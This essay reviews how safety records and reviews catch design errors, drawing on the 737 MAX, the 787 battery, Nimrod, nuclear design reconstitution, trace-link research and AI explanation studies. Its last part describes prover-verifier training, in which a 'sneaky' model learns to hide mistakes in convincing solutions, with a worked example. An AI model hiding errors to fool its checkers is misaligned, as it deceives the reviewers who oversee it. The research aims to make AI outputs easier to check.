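Poorly assembled records were one cause among several. Some facts never reached the FAA in any document, and better filing can't fix that. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed production pressure, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

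US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing and later added more. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The technical review held that extensive delegation is not inherently unsafe if the regulator stays engaged, which the FAA did not do here.

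The FAA office overseeing Boeing's delegated organisation was also thinly staffed. It had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500, with two technical staff for each Boeing programme. The review also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA.

These causes call for different remedies. Doubling the number of FAA engineers would have helped less if they had received the same documents, because the key details weren't visible in them. If the FAA had delegated the review, clearer documents would also have helped less. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so following it was no protection.

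### Assumptions that safety assessments must justify

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) drew attention to unstated assumptions before the MAX was certified. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an empty Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later a battery on another 787 overheated in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing.

Boeing's safety assessment estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, fewer than 0.01 such events would have been expected in the fleet's first 100,000 flight hours, but two occurred before the fleet had flown that long. According to the NTSB's 2014 report on the Boston fire, Boeing had assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent, without fire. In Boston the heat spread from cell to cell. The assessment neither discussed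 this assumption openly nor gave engineering reasons for it.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA give its certification engineers guidance and training to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions, data sources and methods in safety assessments of new technology. Justifying the assumption about the battery would have meant forcing a short circuit in one cell under realistic conditions to see whether the cells next to it caught fire.

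The words "new technology" can exclude a system that its designers don't consider new. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new or novel, partly because a tanker already had it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, and in 2019 recommended that the FAA routinely question manufacturers' assumptions and require substantive support for all of them.

### What US manufacturers must now disclose

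Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must give the FAA certain safety-critical information even where it has delegated approval to them. This includes:

- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that, without a pilot's command, operates something needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed
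- similar details of the autopilot and automatic throttle
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic result
- any handling quality that meets the rules only with the help of software
- safety assessments of these systems and of others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The first and fourth items describe MCAS almost exactly. Manufacturers must also report new information and changes to a design or analysis that would materially alter what they submitted. This should cover a change like the one from Revision C to Revision D. The FAA must set milestones for checking whether a system has changed so much during certification that it counts as novel. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

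The Act is mainly about getting facts to the FAA. It leaves the form of the submission to the agency, so a manufacturer could conceivably disclose everything on the list in a dozen documents that nobody reads together. The FAA would have to prevent that by setting the form.

### Nimrod

A single document that combines everything can fail too. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

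He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Three design decisions over about 20 years had created the danger: the original duct, a cooling system that extended it, and the permanent fitting of equipment for refuelling in the air. A safety case for the whole aircraft ought to catch this kind of hazard, which arises at the boundary between systems.

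BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that a general belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for over 30 years, had turned the case into a paperwork exercise. He called the result riddled with errors. BAE Systems had presented its part as finished while more than 40% of the hazards were still "open" and over 30% were "unclassified", and he found that the company had not made the scale of this clear to the Ministry.

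Critics of safety cases attribute their flaws to the method as well as to poor workmanship. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lay in how this one was made. Haddon-Cave agreed. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people close to the aircraft. The defenders' reply is convincing for Nimrod. A competent case would have had to examine what could leak near the duct, and even this one listed unresolved hazards that a reader could have pursued.

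It's weaker as a defence of the method, because if every safety case that precedes an accident counts as badly made, no accident can count against safety cases. Leveson's proposal also doesn't require giving them up, since a regulator can ask for a safety case and pay somebody else to try to refute it.

The Ministry of Defence had, in a sense, done that by hiring the company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without reading the reports.

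## Recovering links and reasons that were never recorded

BAE Systems wrote its safety case for an aircraft that had been flying for over 30 years, so its engineers had to judge choices others had made long before. Owners of old power stations and old software often have the same problem when they want to change a value and nobody can say why the designers chose it.

Guessing can be dangerous. At the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida, an alarm warned operators when they were running low on the nitrogen that worked valves in the emergency water supply if the normal compressed air failed. Somebody halved the pressure at which the alarm sounded, from 1,000 to 500 pounds per square inch, without an adequate safety evaluation. The plant's procedures also assumed that the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes, which nobody had tested. After inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission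 (NRC) pointed this out in late 1985, a test showed that it lasted six or seven minutes.

At Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC had approved a design with check valves, which let steam through in one direction only. The valves were meant to stop both steam generators from emptying at once if a steam pipe broke and a power supply failed. The owner dropped them because of operational concerns, without considering the effect on safety.

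Both cases come from *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991). In 1989 a team of NRC staff and consultants visited six nuclear operators and one reactor supplier to see how they controlled their designs and how they were recovering lost design information. The visits lasted only two or three days each, and the conclusions are the team's opinions, not NRC requirements.

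Some of the trouble came from US regulations, which define a plant's "design bases" as the functions its parts must perform and the values that set limits for the design. Some operators inferred that they needed to keep the values but not the calculations behind them. Without the calculations, an engineer can't tell how far it is safe to change a value.

### Working backwards

The first step is to list what ought to exist. For an emergency pump, the list would include a calculation showing that water reaches the pump at high enough pressure. Only one of the six operators had drawn up such a list systematically. The others collected what they could find, so they couldn't be sure what was missing.

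Operators then searched their own offices, local warehouses, engineers' personal papers, and the files of the reactor supplier and the original engineering firm. A team might screen more than a million documents for one plant, though far fewer turn out to be relevant. One operator's original engineering firm had closed its local office and later became part of another company. Some of the information existed only in letters, minutes and notes of telephone calls. Some may be in a different plant's files. For example, a designer might have enlarged a tank from an earlier plant in proportion to the reactor's power, leaving the original calculation with the earlier plant's records.

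When the reactor supplier had no more documents to consult, it asked the people who had worked on the design and wrote down their consensus. It urged operators to hurry, because few senior engineers who knew any given system were still working. A consensus is weaker evidence than a dated document, since people who discuss a question can settle on a reason that none of them clearly remembers. Interviewing them separately first and recording where they disagreed would help.

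Engineers can also do new analyses when the original calculations are missing. One operator built detailed computer models of its fluid systems to find out whether they would work, rather than redoing each missing calculation, and discovered several potentially high-risk design problems. Another operator compared its assumptions with what had happened when lightning cut off the plant's outside power. For large numbers of similar items, such as pipe supports, Imbro's team thought engineers could reanalyse just a sufficient sample, provided the results showed adequate margins. Anyone who later altered a support would still have to analyse it.

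Whatever remains unknown goes on a list, with the most dangerous gaps first. Some operators ranked gaps by assuming that the function whose document was missing would fail, then estimating how much that would raise the probability of a core melt. But none of the six operators had a set procedure and schedule for deciding which documents to recreate.

The team's most worrying finding was that operators almost uniformly accepted old calculations because they existed, without properly checking their assumptions, methods or results. A programme run this way can restore the records without correcting errors in the original calculations.

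### What it cost

One operator estimated that each summary document would take 1,500 staff hours and cost about $300,000, including checks against the plant and any missing calculations needed for key values. The operators planned between 18 and 84 documents each. If the estimate held for all of them, a programme would have cost $5 million to $25 million at the prices of the time, but this is only a rough guide because the documents varied so much in scope. Imbro's team expected a well-managed programme to take three to four years.

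Not all operators thought this was worth the money. One with a recently opened plant paid for a trial, decided the result was little more than an embellished description of the system, and stopped. Another had high-quality documents, but its own designers apparently didn't use them because they hadn't helped write them.

The NRC later summarised the survey as showing that the need for such a programme was directly proportional to the plant's age, although the evidence was mixed. The reactor supplier said newer plants needed the records just as much, because their basic designs often dated from a time when documentation was less rigorous.

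### Why the NRC wrote to every operator

For several years the NRC relied on operators to fix the problem voluntarily. The industry's 1990 guidelines concentrated on gathering existing information, not on recreating missing calculations. NRC staff replied that operators should recreate the calculations needed to run the plant safely, and asked the industry body to consider a formal programme, but it declined. In 1993 the NRC proposed asking operators to describe their plans. All but one of the commenters thought the request unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it. Its staff had also cut back on specialised design inspections.

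Operators also had a reason not to search thoroughly. They must report the problems they find, and they feared that a large number of reports would make them look careless.

Special inspections at three nuclear plants, Millstone, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee, found weaknesses that led the NRC to write to every operator (NRC, 1997). At some plants, drawings and procedures did not match the design, according to an NRC press release (1996). In its *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)*, sent on 9 October 1996, the agency concluded that voluntary efforts "have not been effective in all cases". If a plant no longer matched its design bases, its safety systems might not respond properly in an accident.

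Operators had 120 days to reply under oath. They had to describe how they controlled changes and corrected problems, and explain why they had concluded that the equipment and procedures agreed with the design bases. Any operator without a programme to recover its design information had to explain why it had none. The NRC estimated that an average reply would take 400 hours. It also gave operators two years in which they could avoid fines by looking for departures from their safety reports. After that, it could impose heavier fines for departures it found itself. Travers (2000), in *Completion of Staff Followup Activities*, reported that the staff had finished their follow-up inspections.

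The letter asked for current reasons to believe that each plant conformed. An operator could give those without finding out what every designer was thinking in 1968.

### Letting software propose the links

Software can do part of the search when the items are written down. The oldest methods score each pair of texts by the words they share, and a rare word such as "syringe" counts for more than a common one such as "system". These methods work poorly when people use different words for the same thing. For example, the infusion pump's requirement might be worded "stop if air enters the line" and its test "halt motor on bubble detection".

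Adding a second information retrieval method helps only if it finds links the first one missed. *On the Equivalence of Information Retrieval Methods for Automated Traceability Link Recovery* (Oliveto, Gethers and colleagues, 2010) therefore measures how much the links proposed by several methods overlap.

Other tools learn from links that people have already confirmed. *How Effective Is Automated Trace Link Recovery* tested gradient boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, on linking entries in a project's issue tracker to changes in its software. This approach suits a team that has some good links and some gaps, but it is less useful to a team that never recorded any, because the tool has no examples from that project to learn from.

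Language models can recognise that "bubble" and "air in the line" mean the same thing, and they can read code as well as prose. But checking every pair soon takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 requirements and 5,000 code files make five million pairs. Converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, reduces this work because the model then checks only the closest matches. However, it will miss any true link that isn't on this shortlist.

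#### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a tool's proposed links are. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct links that the tool proposed. If a system has 100 correct links and a tool proposes 150 links, 80 of which are correct, its precision is about 53% and its recall is 80%.

- Precision is 80 ÷ 150, or 53%.
- Recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.

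Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score. One version, F2, gives more weight to recall and is calculated as 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall). Here, F2 is 73%.

A reviewer who checks all 150 proposals perfectly will delete the 70 wrong ones and raise precision to 100%. Recall will stay at 80%, because the 20 missing links aren't among the proposals. Somebody has to go back to the documents to find them.

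Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many true links there are, so the team has to estimate recall. It can pick some requirements at random and have an engineer trace them by hand without seeing the tool's proposals. If the engineer finds 40 links and the tool had proposed 30 of them, recall is about 75%.

A score published for another project is a poor substitute for this check. Reliable answer keys are rare, so researchers usually build their own, often for small projects. If the dataset is public, the answers may also have been in a language model's training data.

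### What people do to the proposals

For safety-critical work, a person has to approve the links, so the accuracy that matters is that of the set after this check. Cuddeback (2010), in *Automated Requirements Traceability*, gave 33 people at two universities sets of proposed links, some good and some bad, for a small Java program. The participants' final sets tended to have similar precision and recall, regardless of the quality of the sets they started with.

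Dekhtyar and colleagues repeated the task with 51 more students in *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*. Of these, 38 worked on paper and 13 used a newer version of the tool. The program had 32 requirements, 17 tests and 23 true links. The table gives averages for all 84 participants, grouped by whether the precision and recall of their starting set were above or below 50%.

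| Starting set | People | Change in precision (points) | Change in recall (points) | Final precision | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38 | +34 | 64% | 65% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21 | −11 | 53% | 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −15 | +24 | 61% | 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2 | −7 | 73% | 64% |

People who received a good set of links made it slightly worse on average, lowering its F2 score by 7 points. Those who received the worst sets raised the score by about 36 points. None of the 84 people recovered exactly the right links, although at least one person found each true link.

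The people who started with good sets still finished with the highest precision, and their recall was practically level with the best, so these results are no reason for a tool to propose worse links. The large gains from bad sets are also partly arithmetic. If people end up near 65% wherever they begin, those who start at 30% will improve and those who start at 75% will get worse.

Fourteen participants said they had spent their effort checking all or nearly all of the proposed links. Their final recall averaged 45%, compared with 65% for those who reported checking less, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the starting sets. The fourteen had rejected many true links. The group is small and the effort is self-reported, but the result is a reason not to treat approving a machine's list as the whole job.

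The pattern held at both universities, on paper and on screen, which makes it more credible. But the same group ran these follow-ups with the same small program, and the participants were students who had about an hour to work. Experience made no detectable difference, but few of the students had much, so the study can't show how well a professional would do.

Later researchers have looked for causes. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (2018) proposed a three-step experimental study of whether particular habits, such as reversing an earlier decision, lower accuracy. *Vetting automatically generated trace links* (2018) reported interviews with ten practitioners about what information people need to check a link. Two short texts side by side may not contain enough information to decide whether a link between them is correct.

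### Asking a machine for the reason

A team can also give a language model the drawings, code, minutes and old e-mails and ask why the designers made a choice. If the minutes contain the reason, the model can quote them and a reviewer can look up the passage. If they don't, the model can still write a convincing explanation based on what designers usually do.

At the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska, the operator disconnected two of the 60 cells in a safety battery. An engineer or a model that saw only a drawing with 58 cells could suggest that two had failed, that the plant needed less power than before, or that 60 cells gave too high a voltage during charging. All three explanations fit the drawing, so choosing between them requires evidence that would differ depending on which was true, such as an order for replacement cells or a complaint about the voltage. According to Imbro, the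 third explanation is correct.

Even the true reason didn't show that 58 cells were enough. The operator had relied for that on a 1979 list of electrical loads, which nobody had updated to include equipment connected since. A reviewer would need a current list and a new calculation.

Machine-written reasons are hard to score. Researchers can compare them with the reasons designers recorded, using precision and recall, but a suggestion missing from the record might still be a sound argument that the designers never thought of. Such an argument would be wrong as an account of why they made the decision, but still useful to a reviewer. A fair test would score historical accuracy and usefulness to a reviewer separately, and use decisions whose recorded reasons the model can't have read. Whether a model can reliably explain its own choices is a separate question.

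### What a recovered reason is worth

A reason worked out afterwards is a hypothesis about why the designers did something, so it needs a date and a label marking it as a hypothesis. The labels below would be enough for most files.

| Label | What it rests on | What a reviewer can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A document from the time | What the designers gave as their reason |
| Remembered | A named person, interviewed on a stated date | A lead to check against documents |
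| Inferred | An engineer's or a model's reading of the design | A possible reason, listed with its rivals |
| Recalculated | A new analysis or test | Whether the design works now |
| Unknown | A search that found nothing | A warning to anyone who wants to change the part |

The fourth label can justify keeping a design even when the original reason is permanently lost. Imbro's team took a similar view of operating plants, some of which had needlessly shut down or reduced power because a document was missing. The team thought a system should not count as inoperable merely because of missing documents if it had passed its regular tests and engineers reasonably expected it to work. The operator still had to confirm this provisional judgement within a time that reflected the danger.

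If a part is important, someone other than the person who proposed the reason for it should confirm that reason using current data. Otherwise, an engineer who inferred from an old load list that a battery was large enough may use the same list to confirm it.

Changing a part requires more information than keeping it. A new calculation can show that a part does one job well, but not that it has no other job. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a study of normal operation might have found no use for the check valves, because they were there in case a pipe broke and the power failed on the same day.

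## Whether these records help people find errors

Recovering the lost reasons for a nuclear plant's design could cost millions of dollars. That expense is justified partly by the belief that reviewers find more errors when they have better records. Engineers usually support this belief with accident reports. Researchers have tested it in only a few experiments, and most of those measured something other than review.

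### What accident reports can't measure

Boards of inquiry study failures, so nobody counts the successful projects that relied on an unrecorded assumption as risky as the one behind the Ariane 501 failure.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 projects fail, and that 7 of those 10 had poor records. We can't tell whether poor records contributed to the failures without knowing how many of the other 90 projects also had them.

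| | Projects with poor records | Of these, failed | Projects with good records | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor records are common | 70 | 7 (10%) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Poor records are rare | 20 | 7 (35%) | 80 | 3 (4%) |

Someone who read only the ten accident reports couldn't tell whether poor records make a project more likely to fail, because that depends on how common poor records are. If they are rare, a project with poor records is about nine times as likely to fail, but if they are common, they make no difference here.

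The limited evidence from projects that hadn't failed suggests that gaps are common. None of the seven safety-critical projects that Rempel and colleagues checked fully conformed to its tracing guideline, and Imbro's team found working nuclear plants that had lost design calculations. So investigators who search a failed project's files will probably find gaps, whether or not the gaps did any harm.

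Investigators also know where to look. After Mars Polar Lander was lost, it was clear that the sentence about the height limit was the one that mattered. A reviewer in 1997 might have overlooked it among a great many others.

Accident reports are better at showing how a missing fact can do harm than at showing whether supplying it would have helped. NASA's board could establish that Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators didn't know the spacecraft was sending its own thruster figures, and what they relied on instead. But a board can't rerun the project, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a team given the missing fact would catch the error.

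### Changing software with trace links

In 2012, Mäder and Egyed wrote in *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* that nobody had yet published an evaluation of whether tracing was useful. They gave 52 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects that others had developed, with trace links for only half of the tasks. With the links, people worked 21% faster on average and produced 60% more correct solutions.

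Their larger experiment, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), had 71 participants, who sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With traceability links, they were 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions. The two experiments are so alike that the later one may include data from the earlier one, so counting them as independent confirmations would be unwise.

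These are large effects for a table of links. The 50% is relative, so it could mean that people solved 60 tasks out of 100 instead of 40, or 30 instead of 20. The time saved is easier to compare with the time spent on tracing. In the earlier example of a product with 300 edited requirements a year, engineers spent 175 hours rechecking links. If a typical maintenance task takes two hours, and "24% faster" means 24% less time, links save about half an hour per task. The team would have to do about 365 such tasks a year to save 175 hours. A small team would probably do fewer, so its main reason to trace would be the increase in correct solutions.

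The participants were changing software, though, not reviewing it. An engineer who has to tighten the infusion pump's accuracy from 5% to 3% needs to find the code that controls the motor, and a link to that code helps a lot. A reviewer has to notice that the code is wrong or that necessary code is missing. The link helps the reviewer find the motor controller sooner, but it doesn't help them judge the code.

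Reviewers probably get some of the same benefit, because they also have to understand how a system fits together before they can criticise it. Any estimate of how much they benefit would be a guess.

### Complete links and defect counts

Experiments with set tasks do not show what happens on real projects over several years. In *Preventing Defects*, Rempel and Mäder (2017) addressed this question by examining how the completeness of a project's trace links affects the quality of its software. They present complete tracing as a way to prevent defects.

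Comparisons of this kind are hard to interpret because nobody assigns trace links to projects at random. Suppose one team leaves plenty of time for testing, links 95% of its requirements and ships two defects per thousand lines of code. Another team is always late, links 50% and ships six. A researcher who plots links against defects will see a clear relationship. But if a manager ordered the late team to raise its coverage to 95%, its defects might stay at six, or even increase if the hours came out of testing.

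Researchers can adjust for factors they can measure, such as a project's size and age, but a team's general carefulness is hard to measure and plausibly affects both numbers.

Other influences could make tracing look less useful than it is. A careful team may also log more of the defects it finds, which would make its software look worse than a less careful team's. And a team that traces only its most dangerous or complicated parts will have the most links where defects are most likely. It is therefore hard to tell even whether a correlation between links and defects overstates or understates the benefit of tracing.

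A stronger test would compare components written by the same team. For example, the team could choose at random which of 40 similar components to trace fully, then count the defects in each over the next two years. A difference in defects couldn't then be due to one team being more careful than another, although the team might still pay more attention to the components it was tracing.

### Confused reviewers

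On many projects, software developers check each other's changes before adding them to the product. This practice, called code review, is probably the most common form of design review, and it leaves written comments that researchers can study.

In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues (2019) asked what confuses people during code review. They defined confusion as being uncertain about something or unable to understand it. They surveyed developers in three rounds, getting 54 usable replies, and collected 307 Android code review comments that researchers had already labelled as showing confusion. They then wrote each point from the replies and comments on a card and grouped the cards into themes by hand.

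The researchers identified 30 reasons for confusion. The most common was missing rationale, where the reviewer couldn't tell why someone had made the change. It accounted for 66 of the 507 cards about reasons (13%), followed by questions about qualities such as speed and readability (49) and unfamiliarity with the existing code (47).

About 41% of respondents said they felt confused at least half the time when reviewing other people's changes, compared with 12% when others were reviewing theirs. One would expect this gap if authors know reasons for their changes that reviewers never learn.

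The group collected 98 cards about the effects of confusion. Delay was the most frequent, with 31 cards. Lower review quality and extra discussion had 11 each, and reduced confidence had 10. Eight cards described approving a change without understanding it. One developer described this as "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing" and called it clearly the worst outcome because it lets serious bugs through.

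In a follow-up, the group asked 62 developers how often they were confused for each of 28 reasons. Missing rationale was again among the most frequent reasons, along with long or complex changes, poorly organised work, dependencies between changes, and missing documentation. The researchers also looked for published remedies. Of the 38 articles they found on these five problems, 31 discussed long or complex changes and only three discussed missing rationale.

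This is the most direct evidence that reviewers want reasons and often don't get them, but it has weaknesses as a measurement. The first round of the survey reached about 3,800 Android developers, of whom 17 gave usable answers, and people who are often confused may have been more likely to reply. The evidence for effects on delay and quality comes entirely from respondents, because the review comments didn't mention any. The comments also can't show how common confusion is, because the researchers selected ones that expressed it.

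The researchers measured confusion, not missed defects, and reducing confusion can increase missed defects because a confused reviewer may ask a question. On Ariane 501, a note claiming a "large margin" would have cleared up a reviewer's confusion but might have stopped them from asking for the calculation. One of Ebert's respondents said that being confused sometimes led to a better solution. A record that leaves reviewers with no questions could make reviews faster and more pleasant but leave more errors in the design.

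### Explanations from an AI adviser

Researchers have run many more experiments on the related question of whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. In these experiments, the AI recommends an answer, for instance that a hotel review is fake or that a borrower will repay a loan, and a person makes the final decision. Some participants also get an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

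By 2023 the results looked contradictory. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, the paper argued, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached the answer.

In their example, a person must decide whether to believe an AI's answer that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or accept the answer unchecked. If the AI draws its route, the person can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The explanation spares the person from finding a route, which takes longer than checking one.

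If the AI's route crosses a wall, the check shows that the route is bad, but there may be another way through. How much the check shows also depends on the question. If the AI claims that one of three exits has the shortest route, drawing that route doesn't show whether the routes to the other two are longer. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing the shortest route to every exit would solve this, though the person would still have to trust that each one was the shortest.

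Suppose an AI system recommends a 40 watt-hour battery for the infusion pump because the pump draws 5 watts and must run for 8 hours. A reviewer can multiply the two numbers and look up where each came from. If the system's reason is instead that batteries of this size have proved reliable in medical devices, the reviewer can only agree or disagree.

#### How much checking is worth

Fok and Weld ask whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In their example, an AI classifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. People accept its correct answers and classify the rest themselves. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's, the pair's accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

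Someone who is right 80% of the time alone then reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time reaches 55%. Even a very poor adviser helps a little if people can check it, and a good one helps more. An AI that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer who is right 60% of the time alone would reach 96% together, with fewer than half as many errors as the AI alone. If the reviewer simply trusted the AI, the pair would be right only 90% of the time.

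The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer does as well as usual on the problems the AI gets wrong, which are probably harder than average. It also assumes perfect checking, which no reviewer of a real design can manage.

#### What the experiments show

Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from 25 papers by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer.

| Could people check the answer from the explanation? | Comparisons | Comparisons in which the pair beat both the person and the AI alone |
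|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but pairs also did this without explanations |

The five successes included tasks involving mazes and trivia questions. Most of the 24 others used explanations that showed which facts had influenced the AI, in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

In the studies reviewed, explanations sometimes made results worse. People tend to trust an AI more when it explains itself, and one study found that this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. Seeing the explanation before forming their own view can also anchor people to the AI's answer. When the AI was much better than the people, the extra trust raised their scores, which earlier researchers could easily mistake for better judgement. When the AI was wrong, the extra trust led people to make the same mistake.

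The pattern in the table is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Some of their judgements are debatable. For example, they count written arguments about a long text as uncheckable in one study and interactive ones as checkable in another. The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the explanations. A maze has a definite answer in front of the person, while nobody can be certain in advance whether someone will reoffend. The table also records only whether the pair beat both of its members, not by how much. The theory is plausible, and a fair test would vary how checkable the explanation is while keeping the task the same.

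#### When following the AI is a mistake

Researchers usually say that a person relies too much on an AI if they follow it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that this judges people by luck. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would instead judge the person's strategy by whether it follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

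That standard is fair for someone who wants the most correct answers, but it suits independent review less well. A reviewer who always agrees with a very accurate AI will almost always be right but will never catch the AI's errors. People commission reviews of dangerous systems to catch the rare cases in which the designer, human or machine, is wrong.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

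If checking depends on how an explanation is written, a developer could train an AI system to write explanations that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school maths problems with known answers. Their goal was what they call legibility, meaning that a reader can follow a solution well enough to spot any errors.

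When researchers rewarded a language model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways, and eventually they became largely unintelligible. People judging the solutions under time pressure became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

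#### How the training works

The method trains two models in turn. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A large model, the prover, then learns to write solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct. To earn a reward, these solutions must actually be correct when the prover is in its helpful role and wrong when it is in its sneaky role. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start another round.

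The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject the sneaky prover's wrong ones, however convincing they are. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the sneaky prover has to hide its errors better and the helpful prover has to make its reasoning easier to check.

One of the sneaky solutions answers a problem in which two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution adds up the areas correctly and explains each step politely, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25. It rounds this up to four gallons, giving a cost of $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so the flatmates need three gallons and owe $75 each. Every sentence seems reasonable, so a checker will find the mistake only by repeating the division.

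The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. In the main run it was a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train each model. Training went much the same with verifiers up to about a sixtieth of the prover's size. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't get harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers suspect that these limits are real but could not rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the failures.

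#### What happened when people checked the solutions

In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from different stages of training. They worked for up to four hours without being told how well they were doing. The researchers removed four people who did no better than chance and kept almost 16,000 judgements.

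As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did about as well as they had with the model's original solutions, although the model now solved substantially more problems. The training therefore made the model better at maths without making its solutions harder to check, which rewarding correct answers alone had failed to do.

The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgments. If the result holds up, the process that teaches a model to write checkable arguments also produces a model that writes persuasive wrong ones, so the developer has to make sure users get the helpful version.

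This comparison is closer to a fair test of Fok and Weld's theory, since the task and the time limit stayed the same while the writing changed. It supports their view that checkability matters. But checking a sum for 45 seconds is very different from reviewing a design for a week. The training also requires problems with known answers, and the design of a new aircraft has no known answer to check against.

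#### The cost in accuracy, and an attempt to avoid it

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved 80%. A user of the helpful prover would get twice as many wrong answers in exchange for being able to check them more easily.

Kirchner and colleagues thought the gap might arise because their model had to solve a problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a readable argument. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver to get answers right, then stopped training it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. As before, a sneaky version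 was trained to make wrong answers convincing.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so separating solving from translating removed almost all of the accuracy loss. Kim and Lee point out that their single model may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof, so the comparison may overstate their method's advantage.

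The study didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions. It reports only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people could find errors in them. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator was supposed to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong. During training, the translator lost reward for making a wrong answer convincing. That should help, but only a test with human checkers could show whether people notice the difference.

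A translator's account is also tidied up afterwards, like the documents Parnas and Clements recommended, so it is a poor guide to how the solver reached the solution.

### The experiment that is missing

To test whether a record helps reviewers, researchers can plant errors in a design and give it to two groups, only one of which also gets the record. They have done something close to this with trace links.

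*SafeSlice* describes a tool for safety assessors, who often work for outside regulators and had no part in the design. The tool uses trace links between safety requirements and a design model to extract a slice, which contains the parts of the model relevant to one requirement. On the infusion pump, the slice for "no more than 1 ml after the nurse presses stop" would include the stop key, the motor controller and the timer that cuts the motor's power, but not the screen brightness control. In one case, the slices reduced the number of operations an assessor had to look at by 70%.

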